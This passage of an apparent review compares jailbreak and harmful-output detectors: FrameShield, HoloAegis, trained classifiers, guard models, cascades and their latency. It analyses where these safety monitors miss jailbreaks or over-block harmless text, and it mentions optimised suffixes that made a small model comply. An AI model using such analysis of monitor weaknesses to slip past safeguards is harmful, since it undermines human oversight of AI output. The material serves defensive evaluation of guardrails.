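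The separation was only partial. With Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vector and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vector, the framing explained 22% and the goal explained 18%, so that vector contained almost as much information about the goal as about the framing.

Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It measures how far a prompt's framing is from those of about 1,200 harmless prompts, so it is in effect an allow gate for framings. It rescales the vector so that every direction has equal variance among the harmless prompts, drops the directions that account for 80% of the original variance, and uses the squared length of what remains as the score. If it kept every direction, the score would be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the harmless prompts' mean. FrameShield flags prompts with scores above the 95th percentile.

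One version of FrameShield reads the model's last layer, and another reads a layer chosen with the help of 250 labelled prompts. Farzam and colleagues compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that uses activations:

| Language model | JBShield accuracy | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
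| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

FrameShield usually does better, but it sometimes makes serious errors. A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of harmless prompts. If half the test prompts were harmful, the accuracy of 0.58 and F1 of 0.70 with Llama2-7B's last layer imply that FrameShield flagged about 80% of the harmless prompts.

A second comparison, on the original jailbreaks, gives accuracies of 0.84 to 0.97 for FrameShield and 0.03 to 0.37 for GradSafe. The two methods can't have been tested on the same mix of prompts. GradSafe's accuracy and F1 are consistent with a test set of only harmful prompts, while FrameShield's results with Mistral (accuracy 0.92, F1 0.64) are possible only if at most about a sixth of the prompts were harmful.

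Farzam and colleagues point out that a detector based on framing can generalize to new goals. For the same reason, it may flag a novelist who asks for a harmless scene in the style of a jailbreak. Comparing the goal vector with known harmful goals, which FrameShield doesn't do, would suit a harm gate better because it could reduce the dilution that a long story causes in an ordinary embedding.

### The first words of an answer

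Using activations could make output screening faster, because a gate can read them while the model is still writing. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a gate that tracks the Mahalanobis distances to harmless and malicious examples as the answer develops.

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small pilot by Xu at Dartmouth, tested a simpler version on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Xu added an optimized suffix to each of 800 harmful prompts to get the model to comply. The model gave a harmful answer to 47 and refused 752. For each answer, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens, then measured the mean Euclidean distance from that average to the five nearest refusals and to the five nearest harmful answers in the training set. The score is the distance to refusals minus the distance to harmful answers.

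On a test set of 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals, the AUC was 0.960, but the average precision was only 0.587. Average precision is the mean of the precision measured at each harmful answer when all answers are ranked from highest score to lowest. An AUC of 0.960 means that, on average, 4% of the refusals, or about nine, scored higher than a harmful answer, which is enough to lower precision considerably when there are only 14 harmful answers. At the threshold Xu used, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals, so only about a third of its flags were correct.

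The detector may mainly recognize the standard opening of a refusal. Refusals were close to one another, while harmful answers were about as far from each other as from refusals. The labels also depended partly on refusal language, so the words "I can't" could have affected both the label and the score.

An output gate mostly needs to distinguish harmful answers from ordinary helpful ones rather than from refusals, since blocking a refusal does little damage. Xu found that the average activations of harmful and helpful answers differed by about as much, relative to their spread, as those of harmful answers and refusals. But she reports no detection results for harmful versus helpful answers, and an answer about bleach can begin with the same eight tokens whether it goes on to give a warning or a harmful recipe.

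## What do trained classifiers and language-model judges add?

A trained classifier can work from the same embedding as a distance gate, but it learns from labelled examples which differences between texts matter. A language-model judge reads the text itself, so it can use details that the embedding leaves out. The classifier takes almost no longer to run than a distance gate, while a judge may take from twice to hundreds of times as long.

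### Learning which directions matter

The simplest common classifier, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a text with embedding *z* is harmful as

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The vector *w* holds one weight for each entry of the embedding, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A two-sided gate with one anchor per class also computes a weighted sum, and its weights are the harmful anchor minus the safe one. If those anchors are centroids, the class averages determine the weights, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the labelled texts.

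Suppose four training texts have these values in the first two entries of their embeddings, and the remaining entries average out the same for both classes:

| Text | First two entries | Centroid score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5, 0.1 | +0.12 |
| Harmful | −0.3, 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Harmless | 0.3, −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Harmless | −0.5, −0.1 | −0.12 |

The centroids are at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), so the gate gives both entries a weight of 0.2. If the gate blocks positive scores, it gets the two middle texts wrong. A classifier can learn to ignore the first entry and get all four texts right. It needs harmless examples to learn this, whereas a deny gate can run on harmful ones alone.

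A classifier that takes only embeddings as input cannot recover information the encoder discarded, so it gives two texts with the same embedding the same verdict. Identical embeddings are rare, but the differences between embeddings can be too small or too inconsistent for a classifier to learn. This seems to be the case for quantities, where reweighting the embedding entries barely improved the rankings.

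### Classifiers against vector databases

In an early study, Galinkin and Sablotny compared a vector database with trained classifiers on 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. The vector database found the stored prompts nearest to a new one and averaged their labels. The best classifier was usually a random forest, a set of decision trees that each test entries of the embedding in turn and then vote.

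| Detector and encoder | F1 | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snowflake | 0.833 | 78.1% | 0.9% |
| Neural network, NV-Embed | 0.824 | 86.9% | 2.4% |
| Nearest stored prompt, NV-Embed | 0.793 | 88.0% | 3.1% |
| Ten nearest stored prompts, NV-Embed | 0.754 | 87.4% | 4.1% |

The database caught more jailbreaks than the random forest but blocked over three times as many harmless prompts. Without results at equal false positive rates, it's hard to tell how much of the forest's advantage comes from better separation and how much from a stricter threshold. With the same encoder, the neural network and the nearest-prompt rule differed by only about one percentage point in both detection rate and false positive rate.

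Even that comparison may not use the same test prompts. The classifiers' miss rates all work out to a whole number of missed prompts out of 320 jailbreaks, but the database's don't. The nearest-prompt F1 also matches its cross-validation average to four decimals. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, and there the random forest's lead was much larger, 0.97 against 0.79.

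On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the random forest had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.30 for PromptGuard, the best of the public detectors tested. But JailbreakHub and most of the training prompts came from the same research group, so the two sets may overlap. On ToxicChat, the forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks, while PromptGuard missed 19%. The performance of a classifier trained on embeddings evidently still depends on where its examples came from.

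Galinkin and Sablotny suggest that a classifier on a fixed encoder detects jailbreaks better than a model trained end to end. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found the opposite on known jailbreaks, where an end-to-end BERT model clearly beat every combination of separate features and classifier.

### Training the encoder instead

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested a distance rule and a logistic-regression classifier on the same encoder. The distance rule compares a text with the nearest of several harmful and several harmless centroids. They also fine-tuned the encoder on labelled pairs, which moved texts of the same class closer together and texts of different classes further apart.

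| Test set | Distances, original encoder | Distances, fine-tuned | Classifier, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak, prompts | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails, questions with answers | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs, disguised prompts | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning improved the classifier's accuracy by at most 12.6 points on any of the four sets. With the original encoder, the classifier must therefore have been more accurate than the distance rule by at least 2.5 points on WildGuardMix, 4 on WildJailbreak and 11 on TomGibbs. Some of that lead may come from the 36,000 more labelled examples that the classifier had than the distance rule on each of the three larger sets.

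Fine-tuning the encoder nearly closes the gap between plain distances and trained weights on the two ordinary prompt sets, because the encoder learns which directions matter. But the operator then needs thousands of labelled texts to train the gate, rather than just a set of anchors on a general-purpose encoder.

The BeaverTails row is also relevant to checking outputs, because its labels depend on the answer. Even with the fine-tuned encoder, the distance rule missed 23% of the harmful pairs and flagged 15% of the safe ones.

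Qiu and Li then tested each detector on the other three datasets without adjusting it. The distance rule averaged 71.9% accuracy and the classifier 70.3%, which they interpret as the distance rule being more robust. Nearly all of the difference comes from detectors trained on TomGibbs, where the classifier's threshold led it to flag 72% to 91% of harmless texts in the other datasets. Without those three transfers, the distance rule leads by only 0.2 points.

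### HoloAegis against two guard models

Li and colleagues compared HoloAegis with two guard models, WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-2B, on identical sets of texts. These are the AUCs:

| Test set | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma-2B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, 1,500 texts | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench, 320 texts | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |
| XSTest, 225 texts | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |

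They attribute the results to differences in what the two kinds of checker respond to. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, which lie close together in the embedding space, so a distance gate finds them easily. A judge has to match a request to a category in its policy, and ShieldGemma's published categories don't cover some of HarmBench's harms, such as copyright violations, phishing and psychological manipulation. Judges do better than the gate on XSTest because its verdicts depend on context that a judge can read.

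The explanation for XSTest is convincing, but the one for HarmBench has problems. A missing category should push an AUC toward 0.5, not down to 0.34. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also gives WildGuard an F1 of 98.9 out of 100 on HarmBench's prompts, which means it catches about 98% of them. Unless the two tests used different selections of prompts, WildGuard's AUC must be as low as 0.789 largely because it gave high scores to the harmless comparison texts, whose origin is unclear.

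Both judges also ran unmodified, so the tie on ToxicChat is between a gate fitted to that dataset's labels and a judge applying its own policy.

### Newer guard models

WildGuard and ShieldGemma date from 2024. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares them with guard models from 2025 on seven sets of English prompts and seven of answers. Qwen3Guard can treat controversial texts as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the report's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to choose one, so the averages here use strict mode throughout:

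| Guard model | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.4 | 62.2 |

The best of these newer models is barely ahead of WildGuard at screening prompts, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters now screens answers better than WildGuard, which has 7 billion.

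The choice of policy can matter more than the choice of model. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 versus 76.0 in loose mode.

Results from 2026 show the same spread among models that screen answers. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful answers across five benchmarks, while Roblox Guard 1.0 caught 86.3%. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports an average F1 of 0.836 for its own 0.8-billion-parameter model on six sets of answers. Most of these figures come from developers testing their own models against competitors, and published scores for the same model can differ. Llama Guard 3-8B has an F1 of 0.54 on ToxicChat according to Qwen3Guard's developers and 0.30 according to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026).

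Trained judges can also learn shortcuts. An early version of HaloGuard was tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, because it had learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. In 98% of the unsafe training answers, the harm began with the first token, so the model could do well without using the later tokens. Further training on 106,043 answers built to expose such errors raised its average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. A distance gate that embeds only the answer can't take this shortcut, but it lacks the context needed to interpret an answer such as "Sure, here is the recipe".

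Operators can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested several such judges with short instructions, detailed instructions and instructions to reason step by step. Their company sells a competing guardrail, and the judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning raised F1 on WildJailbreak's attacks from 0.778 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.963 to 0.821 on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. If every prompt in that set is harmless, these scores imply that the share wrongly blocked rose from about 7% to 30%.

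### Sending uncertain texts to a judge

A cascade runs the cheap gate on every text and the judge only on those the gate finds uncertain. Li and colleagues sent texts to WildGuard if HoloAegis's score fell within a band around 0.5. The last two columns show how well each checker separated the texts inside that band:

| Test set | AUC of the cascade | HoloAegis, inside the band | WildGuard, inside the band |
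|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| HarmBench | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ToxicChat | 0.975 | not reported | not reported |

On XSTest, the cascade raised the AUC from the gate's 0.62 to 0.94, but only by sending 96% of the texts to WildGuard, which would have scored 0.98 alone. On HarmBench, it lowered the AUC from the gate's 0.99 to 0.84 by sending texts to WildGuard, which was weaker there. Part of that drop may come from ranking the gate's scores and WildGuard's probabilities on a single scale. The cascade beat both checkers only on ToxicChat, where they were equally good alone. That gain presumably came from the two making different mistakes.

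Closeness to the threshold says at most how likely the gate is to be wrong. Whether to escalate a text also depends on how likely the judge is to be wrong about it. Suppose 200 texts fall inside the band:

| Texts in the band | Gate correct | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless-sounding or alarming questions | 60 | 95 |
| 100 blunt commands | 93 | 80 |
| Total | 153 | 175 |

Escalating everything in the band gets 175 right, but escalating only the questions gets 188 right. The gate's score can't distinguish the questions from the other inputs in the band, since both lie equally close to the threshold. The cascade can also fail to escalate an input that needs a judge. A safety warning that repeats a harmful anchor's words may score far above the threshold, so the cascade would block it without sending it to a judge that could recognize it as a warning.

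Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, found the same problem with two versions of Llama Guard 3. On WildGuardMix, the small version had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router, which used the large model only where it was right and the small one wrong, would reach 0.81 while sending just 5% of the texts to the large model. But the small model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which texts to send. They point out that even a perfectly calibrated small model can't predict whether the larger one will classify a text correctly.

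They therefore trained a small network to recognize the texts on which the large model corrects the small one. Its F1 at finding those texts averaged 0.50 over six datasets, compared with 0.35 for routing by uncertainty, though uncertainty did better on one dataset. The operator of a distance gate could train a similar router on embeddings, using texts that both the gate and the judge have already scored.

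Li and colleagues recommend a simpler rule of testing both checkers on each domain and using the better one there. This suits a service that handles one kind of text. A general chatbot would first have to identify each message's domain, and its mistakes in doing so would add to the checkers' own.

### Time and memory

The 3.2 MB figure for HoloAegis covers only its anchors. Its encoder, BGE-small, has about 33 million parameters, which take up roughly 130 MB at four bytes each. The whole gate therefore needs about 1/100 of WildGuard's 14 GB, not the 1/4,000 that Li and colleagues give, though it is still small enough to run on almost any server.

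The encoder also takes nearly all the time, 10.4 of the 10.6 milliseconds reported for one text. Comparing distances takes 0.15. Another table in the same paper lists 16.2 milliseconds for BGE-small and 10.4 for the larger BGE-base, so the total may have been reported for the wrong encoder. Either way, replacing the distances with logistic regression would change the total by a fraction of a millisecond. An operator who has already labelled examples of both classes to make anchors therefore gains no meaningful speed by using distances instead of a classifier trained on those examples.

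| Checker | Typical time per text |
|---|---|
| HoloAegis, including its encoder | 11 ms |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 86 ms |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 1,040 ms |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 4,816 ms |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 8,588 ms |

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports the Llama Guard times, and Kuamr and colleagues report those for GPT-4o and Claude. The tests used different setups, so only large differences between their results are informative. Kuamr and colleagues also measured about 1 to 1.5 seconds for a version of Llama Guard and about 0.04 to 0.08 seconds for two small trained classifiers.

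A cascade's average time per text is the gate's time plus the judge's time multiplied by the share of texts escalated. If the gate takes 10.6 milliseconds and the judge takes 180, a cascade that escalates 20% of texts takes about 47 milliseconds on average. If it escalates more than 94%, it is slower than running the judge alone on every text. On XSTest, the cascade escalated 96%.

Some judges can check an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas the distance gate needs the complete answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a guard that scores each token as it is generated, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 processor screens 64 answers at once. That adds up to 185 milliseconds for a 500-token answer, which is more than HoloAegis needs, but the work is spread over the time the model takes to write, and the guard can stop a harmful answer partway through.
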